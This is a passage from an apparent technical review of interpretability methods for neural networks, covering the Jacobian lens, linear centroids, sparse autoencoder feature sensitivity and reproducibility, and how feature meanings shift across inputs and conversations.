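The extension makes other parts of the graph more local. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To limit the number of routes, the researchers switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this puts the blocks' nonlinear steps back in the graph, so the connections through them are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that some of these connections may be uninterpretable or apply only to the prompt under study. The scores also leave out part of the explanation, since tokens compete for attention and a head may attend to one token because the others scored low.

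### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph has to be local because the connections through attention change from prompt to prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average over this variation. Their Jacobian lens gives each word in a model's vocabulary one fixed direction at each layer.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to it affects the final activation at that token and at every later token t′, and a Jacobian describes each of these effects. The lens is their average:

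J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over all t and t′ ≥ t

The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, which turn a final activation into a probability for each word:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the final normalisation, U is the table of weights that gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. Each row of U·J(ℓ) is the direction for one word, called its lens vector. (Strictly, each vector belongs to a token, not a word.)

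Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to turn an activation into a particular word and the special use of that activation in the prompt. The average should keep mostly the general tendency. An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaged matrix and applies the model's last steps directly to the activation. It works reasonably well in late layers, where the two methods agree closely, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens's word lists are mostly noise.

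The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order, each at a later layer than the one before. Anthropic also uses the lens to look for unspoken reasoning when it audits its models.

### Swapping one word for another

A word on the list might reflect a computation without contributing to it. To test this, the researchers measure how much of each of two lens vectors an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

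Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After this swap, with "ant" replacing "spider", it answers 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the answer for the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17 percent of its depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer, which makes it less likely that the swap works only because the vector for "ant" contains some of "6".

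The researchers also tested whether one vector works in many contexts. They changed the activation from "France" to "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The same change had a different effect on each output, but the vector's role stayed the same. Hoang and colleagues' measure of steady effects would not detect this kind of consistency.

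The swap worked less well in a larger test with 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. It produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word's vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its directions for them may not match the lens vectors.

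Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance. They extracted directions for various concepts without the lens and split each into its J-space part and the rest. When the model had to name an item it had thought of, swapping along the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the rest. Yet the J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the direction's variance.

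Many tasks don't depend on the part of the computation that the lens describes. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations while it read the question. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Another test removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on the prompts with an unspoken step fell close to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. The lens therefore gives a shared vocabulary for one kind of computation, but much of the model's computation doesn't use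 it.

The basic effect also occurs in models other than Claude. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 open models from five families. In all but one model, adding a word's vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92 percent of the words tested. The vectors also predicted side effects on the other words, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. Such tests show that the vectors influence what a model says, but not that the model uses them to reason.

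### Public reviews of the lens

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace of neuroscience, a small shared store that many parts of the brain can read. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters this store. Anthropic invited outside reviews, including one by Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" because it separates what a model is ready to report from what happens to affect its output in one context.

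Dehaene and Naccache were less sure that the J-space works like the brain's workspace. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and they wrote in their first draft that the paper hadn't shown the same for the J-space. Anthropic then added an experiment with inputs halfway between two countries. Early layers represented a mixture, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activation settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition, though their heading still reads that the effect "remains to be fully demonstrated". They also thought that 25 active words was a lot for a workspace, but noted that several words can describe one idea. Later analyses suggested a total of about six ideas. Readers of the lens's word lists therefore have to group related words, much as readers of attribution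 graphs group features.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the whole analysis rests on reportability. He argues that the lens finds directions that make a model output certain words, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues agree that some connection with verbal reports is built in. The objection is weaker against the spider experiment, in which the model outputs neither "spider" nor "ant" and the swap changes a number.

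Hoel also disputes the claim that the J-space belongs to a distinct band of middle layers. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel points out that open models show no clear division into early, middle and late layers, even with Anthropic's own code. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more gradual in some models. axrlab adds that another invited reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model with more positive results.

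The vocabulary is a more basic limit. The standard lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the lens only approximates the model's "true workspace". A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

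### What an average keeps

An average of Jacobians isn't obviously useful. The small network's four linear regions each cover a quarter of the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1, and their gradients are (0, 0), (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, 3). The average is (0.5, 1.5), which isn't the gradient in any region. It also suggests that raising x₁ raises the output, but in the region with gradient (−1, 1), raising x₁ lowers it.

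Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that averaging a language model's Jacobians over contexts can hide how each one treats different directions. Suppose half of the contexts have a Jacobian that multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, and the other half have the reverse. Each Jacobian amplifies one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average multiplies both by 5.5. The researchers computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, using text ranging from Wikipedia articles to recipes, and the average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians in how its strength was spread over directions.

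To find out what survives the averaging, they ask how strongly the lens responds to a direction v of length one. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian in context c from a token to the final activation τ tokens later, and let G(c) be its average over τ. Then J is the average of G(c) over contexts, and the strength of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect, ‖K(c, τ)v‖, over contexts and later tokens. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the effect points the same way at each later token. The last number is the context coherence:

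ρ_c(v) = ‖average of G(c)v over contexts‖ / average of ‖G(c)v‖ over contexts

This ratio also runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the direction has the same kind of effect in every context, so that the effects add up, and close to 0 when the effects are unrelated or opposed and largely cancel. The lens therefore picks out directions whose effects are large, steady along the text and similar across contexts.

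The small network has no later tokens, so only the magnitude and the context coherence matter. The effects of x₁ in the four regions are 0, 2, −1 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their average absolute value is 1, so the context coherence of x₁ is 0.5. The effects of x₂ are 0, 2, 1 and 3. Both averages are 1.5, so its context coherence is 1. Multiplying each context coherence by the corresponding magnitude, 1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, gives back the average gradient of (0.5, 1.5).

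A context coherence of 1 means that a direction's effects all point the same way, but they can still be much stronger in some contexts than in others. The effect of x₂, for example, never changes sign but ranges from 0 to 3. Context coherence also measures only a direction's effects, not what activates it, so it covers only half of cross-input consistency.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that predict tokens from a process with three hidden variables. They could make one variable's influence last longer, change more quickly along the text or depend more on context. The lens ranked the variables in nearly the order the theory predicts, although the results were noisier for context coherence. In the context-coherence test, the variable that should have had no coherent effect had a fairly coherent one in the trained transformers. This hints that transformers may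 tend to learn features that work the same way everywhere, but the models had only two layers and the task was artificial.

The theory also explains why the J-space's share of variance is a poor measure of its importance. Ostrow and colleagues imagine one direction that always has the same effect and another whose effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging the Jacobians keeps only the first. The activations could vary a lot along that direction or hardly at all, because the Jacobians don't depend on how much the activations vary. The 10 percent figure is therefore equally compatible with the lens having found either the most important directions in the model or only minor ones.

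The lens is built to find directions that have similar effects across contexts, so finding them is not evidence that most directions behave this way. If a direction's effect reverses when a prompt includes the statement that today is "opposite day", that effect would tend to cancel out in the average. Ostrow and colleagues suggest building other lenses to find what this one suppresses, including one for directions with low context coherence. They have already built a version that finds effects that alternate from token to token, which may be useful for studying grammar.

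### Shared directions among local maps

Instead of averaging the Jacobians, an analyst can keep one for each input and look for patterns among them. Golden proposed this for frozen maps, but such maps have millions of entries. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, reduce each Jacobian to a single vector, its centroid, by adding up its rows:

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ 1

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so each entry of μ(x) sums the effects of one input coordinate on all the outputs. The name "centroid" comes from a geometric description that gives each linear region a radius and a centre, which may lie outside the region. All inputs in the same region of a ReLU network have the same centroid, while in smooth networks such as transformers the centroid changes gradually with the input.

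In the small network's hidden layer, the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) when both units are on, so the centroid, which is the sum of the rows, is (2, 0). With only h₁ on, the centroid is (1, 1), and with only h₂ on, it is (1, −1). The inputs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.6) have different activations, (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), but the same centroid, because both units are on for both inputs. Adding the rows also loses information. A layer whose Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) would compute something quite different but have the same centroid, (2, 0).

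The hypothesis is that a network's features are directions in the space of these centroids, not in the space of activations. Walker and colleagues argue that a direction in the activations may have no effect on the output, since later layers can discard it. This happened in the example where a later ReLU made h₁ irrelevant. A centroid comes from the network's derivatives, so it should reflect only information that affects the part of the network under study.

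They tested this on FashionMNIST, a collection of images of clothing, by tinting the images with ten colours. In some versions the colour matched the type of clothing, in others it was random, and the rest fell in between. They trained five networks on each version to recognise the clothing, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the colour from the network's activations or from its centroids. The probe could predict the colour from the activations even when colour was random and so didn't help with the task. It could predict the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour did help. An analyst who used the activations alone could have concluded that the network relied on colour when it didn't.

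A sparse autoencoder can also be trained on centroids instead of activations, which restores a single dictionary for all inputs. Walker and colleagues did this for DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. A simple classifier identified the classes in new images more accurately using features learned from centroids than using features learned from activations, and more of the centroid features were active on those images. Computing the centroids took only 10 to 15 percent longer than extracting the activations.

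They then compared the dictionary with one for the newer DINOv3 by finding the closest DINOv3 feature to each DINOv2 feature. The centroid features matched closely, but a large share of the activation features had a best match with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The researchers conclude that these features are artefacts, but the low similarity doesn't establish this, because separately trained models can represent the same feature along different axes. The result still suggests that centroid features are easier to match between these two models.

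There is less evidence from language models. Earlier researchers had identified a neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps predict the word "an". When Walker and colleagues changed each neuron in that layer and measured how far the centroid moved, this neuron ranked in about the top 0.2 percent. They also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and tested them on true and false statements. Probes that used centroids did better than those that used activations.

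Centroid features are harder to test by intervention than ordinary dictionary features. An analyst can change an activation during a run and see how the output changes. But a centroid describes how the network would respond to small changes, and the network never computes it. To change the centroid, an analyst has to change the input or the network, which usually alters other things too.

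## Whether features keep their meaning from input to input

Attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens and linear centroids all give a direction one label and apply it to every prompt. The label is useful only if the direction means the same thing on every prompt, which researchers can check on only a small share of possible inputs. Reproducibility is a related property: whether a second training run finds the same features. A feature can be reproducible without being consistent across inputs, or consistent without being reproducible. Reproducibility still matters because a dictionary that depends on chance is weaker evidence that the network itself uses those features.

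### The BERT illusion

Early evidence that a neuron's apparent meaning can change between datasets came from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked neurons in the model's final layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase.

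The researchers judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were a neuron's top examples and which were random. They agreed on a pattern in more than 80 percent of the top sets and 14 percent of the random ones. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a unit's top examples was poor evidence that the unit had a meaning of its own.

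Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, but each dataset has different neighbours. Some directions may still have a meaning that holds across datasets. For about a quarter of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron within a single dataset. This happened in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets for 7.4 percent of pairs.

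### A factuality direction that reverses

A direction that researchers fit to a concept can also change its meaning, even within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct about half the time. They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded its activation at the answer token. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers.

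Let φ(q, a) be the score along this direction for answer a to question q. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, the margin is

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ], summed over the questions

A question whose factual answer scores 3 and whose non-factual answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If those scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that the direction now scores non-factual answers higher overall than factual ones.

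In the first test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin for new science questions then became negative. This might only mean that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate factual from non-factual answers in both.

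The new direction reversed too. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions on the topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), where the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

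The reversal also occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. It appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted in later layers. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker change, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little. The researchers used only a few conversations and made them deliberately extreme, so the results show that such reversals can happen but not how common they are.

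The effects of a direction can reverse as well. The researchers fitted another direction at the token before the answer and added it to the activations, a technique called steering. With no earlier conversation, this pushed Gemma towards answering "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same change pushed Gemma towards "no" on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the change still had roughly its original effect. A direction like this would have low context coherence, so the Jacobian lens would tend to average it out. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the researchers steered with a different direction.

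### What the direction may be tracking

The direction may have kept its meaning, and the researchers may have mislabelled it. It may track what the model's current role would assert, which usually matches the facts. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation themselves. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, perhaps because they were explicitly fiction. Role-play also fits the steady margin on generic questions, since a model playing a god can still say that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

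The opposite-day control complicates this reply. A model playing that game also asserts falsehoods, but the refitted direction doesn't follow them. The label would therefore have to be something like "what the current role sincerely holds", which is harder to define and test.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from the role's views more carefully. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether transmits light, with false statements the character would have rejected. They scored the statements with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

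If the probe tracked only the role's views, claims the character believed should have scored close to 1. After fine-tuning on answers written in character, they averaged 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. The role had some influence, because playing it lowered scores less for claims the character believed than for claims the character would have rejected. This was true of all 15 characters, with both prompting and fine-tuning. The probe therefore seems to respond mostly to truth and partly to the role.

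It is unclear why the reversal was so much larger in Gemma. Playing Darwin on instruction is an open pretence, like the science fiction stories, whereas the scripted conversations presented the strange claims as the model's own. The experiments also used different models and trained their probes on different data.

Lampinen and colleagues' questions can't show whether the direction tracks the role's views or simply reverses for a whole topic. In their conversations, the role answered most on-topic questions wrongly and most other questions correctly, so both explanations predict the same result. A better test would add on-topic questions that the role still answers correctly. The expected signs of the margin are:

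| Question | If the direction tracks truth | If it tracks the role's views | If it reverses for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic, role answers correctly | + | + | + |
| On topic, role answers wrongly | + | − | − |
| On topic, role answers correctly | + | + | − |

If the direction tracks the role's views, an analyst could keep using it under a new label. If it reverses for whole topics, its meaning depends on the conversation, and the analyst would have to work it out again each time. Researchers would need to settle on the role's answers before measuring the scores, because afterwards they could find a label to fit almost any pattern.

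### Features that miss their own concept

A dictionary feature can be inconsistent in a milder way if it stands for the same thing whenever it is active but is inactive on some inputs where that thing is present. Its top examples can't reveal this, because they include only inputs on which it was active.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for texts that should activate a feature but don't. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. If the examples all mention watermelons, for instance, a new text might describe a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

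The researchers tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose activations were easy to predict from a short description, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts meant to activate them, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the texts were at fault, the researchers showed people 62 that had failed to activate a feature. People judged 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate the feature.

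Features in wider dictionaries were less sensitive, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those of about 65,000. A typical feature in the widest dictionaries would therefore miss about one in seven texts like its own examples. These figures describe common features, because Tian and colleagues excluded those that were rarely active or that often needed more surrounding text to become active. The exclusions removed 79 percent of the features in the widest dictionaries.

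One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network represents mathematics with one direction of length 1 and algebra with another, at right angles to the first. Its activation on a text about algebra is the sum of the two. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs both features to rebuild this sum, each with a value of 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty on activity is 0.2. But the algebra feature could instead point along the sum, which has a length of 1.41. It could then rebuild the sum without the mathematics feature, with a penalty of 0.14.

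Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the second. The "mathematics" feature then activates on geometry and statistics but not on algebra. Its label correctly describes every text that activates the feature, but an analyst who used the feature to find mathematical texts would miss those on algebra.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) measured how often a feature that responded to the prefix "a" was active on inputs beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 512 features, it was active on 96 percent of them. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the closest match was active on only 24 percent, while a separate "ab" feature was active on 87 percent.

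Absorption need not reflect anything about the network. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any dictionary with the lowest possible loss must satisfy. For two features with activations z₁ and z₂, let θ be the angle between their directions and m the average of z₂. If z₂ is sometimes zero, the condition is that

−cos θ lies within the range of (z₂ − m)/m over the inputs where z₁ = 0

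Suppose z₁ is the mathematics feature and z₂ is the algebra feature. Whenever z₁ is zero, z₂ is zero too, so the fraction is always −1 and cos θ must be 1. The two features would then have the same direction and be a single feature. So an optimal dictionary of this kind can't contain a feature that is active only when another one is, even if the network uses both concepts.

Dorrell concludes that the way features split in wider dictionaries isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies of concepts. The same conditions can also be used to check real dictionaries. They hold on the training data but fail more often as the test data become less similar to it. An analyst therefore has less reason to trust a dictionary on unfamiliar text, even if its features looked well behaved during training.

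### Two runs, two dictionaries

If a network has one natural set of features, two training runs on the same activations should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions matched, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features.

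In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42 percent of their features. Across nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

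The number of features in an autoencoder makes a large difference to how well separate runs match. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper on models trained to reason, five runs of an autoencoder with 15 features matched 93.3 percent of the time on average. Such a small set of features may be stable because it only describes broad categories.

Even a feature found in every run might not be a basic unit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's features. According to Paulo and Belrose, it split the features into more specific ones, whereas canonical units would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Peng and colleagues found a feature in a dictionary of 4,096 that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers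 films. A dictionary of 131,072 had separate features for these. An analyst who found the broader feature active on two prompts might wrongly conclude that the prompts had something in common.

Instability may be less damaging than the low overlap suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 percent. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, and less than removing a quarter as many stable features did.

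Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. The three arrows at 120 degrees to one another show how this can happen. If activations are spread evenly over a plane, turning all three arrows by 60 degrees produces a dictionary that works equally well. The closest arrows from the two dictionaries then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a comparison would find no shared features, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Their autoencoders recovered ordinary features reliably, but features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

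They also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic tests still rated many features as interpretable, but few were stable. Checking reproducibility can therefore identify features that have a plausible label by accident. It can't show that a reproducible feature keeps its meaning on new inputs, because every run uses the same data and could learn the same dataset-specific pattern.

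### Whether better training would help

Some researchers attribute the instability to the design and training of autoencoders. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, report a consistency of 0.80 between runs for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number k of features active. This figure is the average similarity of the paired features, while Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent is the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable. An average of 0.80 could mean that 60 percent of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.5.

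There is also a mathematical argument that two runs can agree. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about dictionaries in which different combinations of k features always produce different activations. If two such dictionaries rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. The number of activations that the theorem uses is

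n = k · C(N, k)²

where N is the number of features. With four features, two of them active, n is 72. With 16,384 features and 64 active, it has more than 300 digits. Fewer activations may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and real autoencoders never rebuild their activations exactly.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary isn't sufficient either. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 0.5) is the first direction plus 0.5 of the second, and also 0.5 of the first plus 0.71 of the third. Both combinations have two active features and rebuild the activation exactly. Two runs could therefore learn identical directions and still activate different features on the same input.

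Nelson and colleagues show that this ambiguity nearly disappears if the combinations of features that occur in the data satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, where z is a list of feature activations and D turns it into an activation of the network. In the example, subtracting one code from the other gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), which D turns into zero, so the inequality on the left fails. Changes to the architecture and training that brought dictionaries closer to this condition made them more stable.

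Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that stable units exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from some fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones.

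The researchers explain the second result with an imaginary vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, that person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so the invented word saves no space. The theorem's guarantee is fairly weak, however. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, they recovered many more atoms.

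According to the theory, features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. When they compared features by the inputs that activated them, the figure was 60 to 66 percent. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for a standard method that doesn't use sparsity.

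The theory also predicts that absorbed features will return. The feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. It no longer declined when the researchers let more features be active in the smaller dictionaries. This suggests that absorption occurs partly because training allows too few active features. Dorrell's condition doesn't rule out such a recovery, because it applies to autoencoders trained with a penalty on activity, while Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active features.

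These results are hard to reconcile with the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in wider dictionaries. Having more active features also raised sensitivity in their tests, but the average at a million features never exceeded 0.87 in the range they tried. Peng and colleagues searched the dictionary for the feature that best matched a known concept, while Tian and colleagues tested a sample of all its common features. A wide dictionary could contain an excellent feature for "a" along with many unreliable ones. Running both tests on the same dictionaries, with a conversational language model, would show whether larger dictionaries solve the problem or only add some good features.

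More training alone doesn't seem to eliminate unstable features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, their share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. An older design that penalises activity had almost none, but its reconstruction error was higher.

### Concepts that are curved

Concepts may also be stable without being single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved sets, or manifolds, where position represents a continuous quantity. They show that an autoencoder can capture a manifold with a small group of features that together span all of it, or with many features that each cover a small piece.

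Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, moving 15 degrees per hour. Four features pointing towards midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm can reconstruct every point on the circle. Each is active for half the day, so none stands for a particular time. Alternatively, a feature could have the activation ReLU(cos α − 0.9), where α is the angle from noon. It would be active only from about 10:15 am to 1:45 pm, so "around noon" would be an accurate label. But a second training run might divide the circle at different points, and no single feature would represent the time of day as a whole.

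A curved concept could also make a fitted direction reverse. If a network represented times of day on a circle and an analyst used only times between midnight and noon, the direction from midnight to noon would seem to mean "later". In the afternoon, that direction would rank later times as earlier, even though the network hadn't changed. Factuality might behave like this if conversations move a topic to a different part of a curved set, but the reversals in Gemma are not evidence for this over the role-play explanation.

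Testing groups of features would help to distinguish these cases. When a feature is inactive on a text similar to its examples, researchers could check which related features are active. If absorption is the cause, a more specific feature should be active, such as "algebra" instead of "mathematics", whereas a curved concept should activate a neighbouring feature, such as "early afternoon" instead of "around noon". In either case, the group could keep its meaning even though no single feature covers the whole concept. If no related feature is active, a probe could show whether the activation contains the information at all.

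A group that reliably covers a concept might still play no part in the computation. To check this, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which later steps an intervention should change and which it should not. For the time of day, researchers could move an activation 15 degrees along the circle. If the network uses the circle, its answers about the time should shift by an hour from any starting point, while those about unrelated subjects should stay the same.

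## What a shared vocabulary costs in accuracy

Even a dictionary whose features always kept their meaning could leave out much of what a network does. The same features have to describe every input, and training limits how many can be active at once, so most activations contain something the dictionary can't express. A local explanation can fit its own input exactly, but nothing in it carries over to other inputs.

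### Paying once or paying each time

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending messages. To send a network's activations to a friend, we first send the dictionary, which we do only once. For each activation we then send a short code that lists the active features and their strengths. The length of an explanation is the number of bits we have to send. If the friend needs the exact activations, we also have to send a correction for whatever the dictionary missed. For n activations, the totals are:

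shared dictionary: dictionary + n × (code + correction)

separate explanations: n × (full explanation)

The code takes at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the number of features in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each active feature's strength. The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature.

One open dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Identifying an active feature takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so the code for one activation takes 65 × (14.6 + 7), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376. The dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision, so the bits saved exceed the bits needed to send the dictionary after roughly 34,000 tokens,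 which is very little text for a language model.

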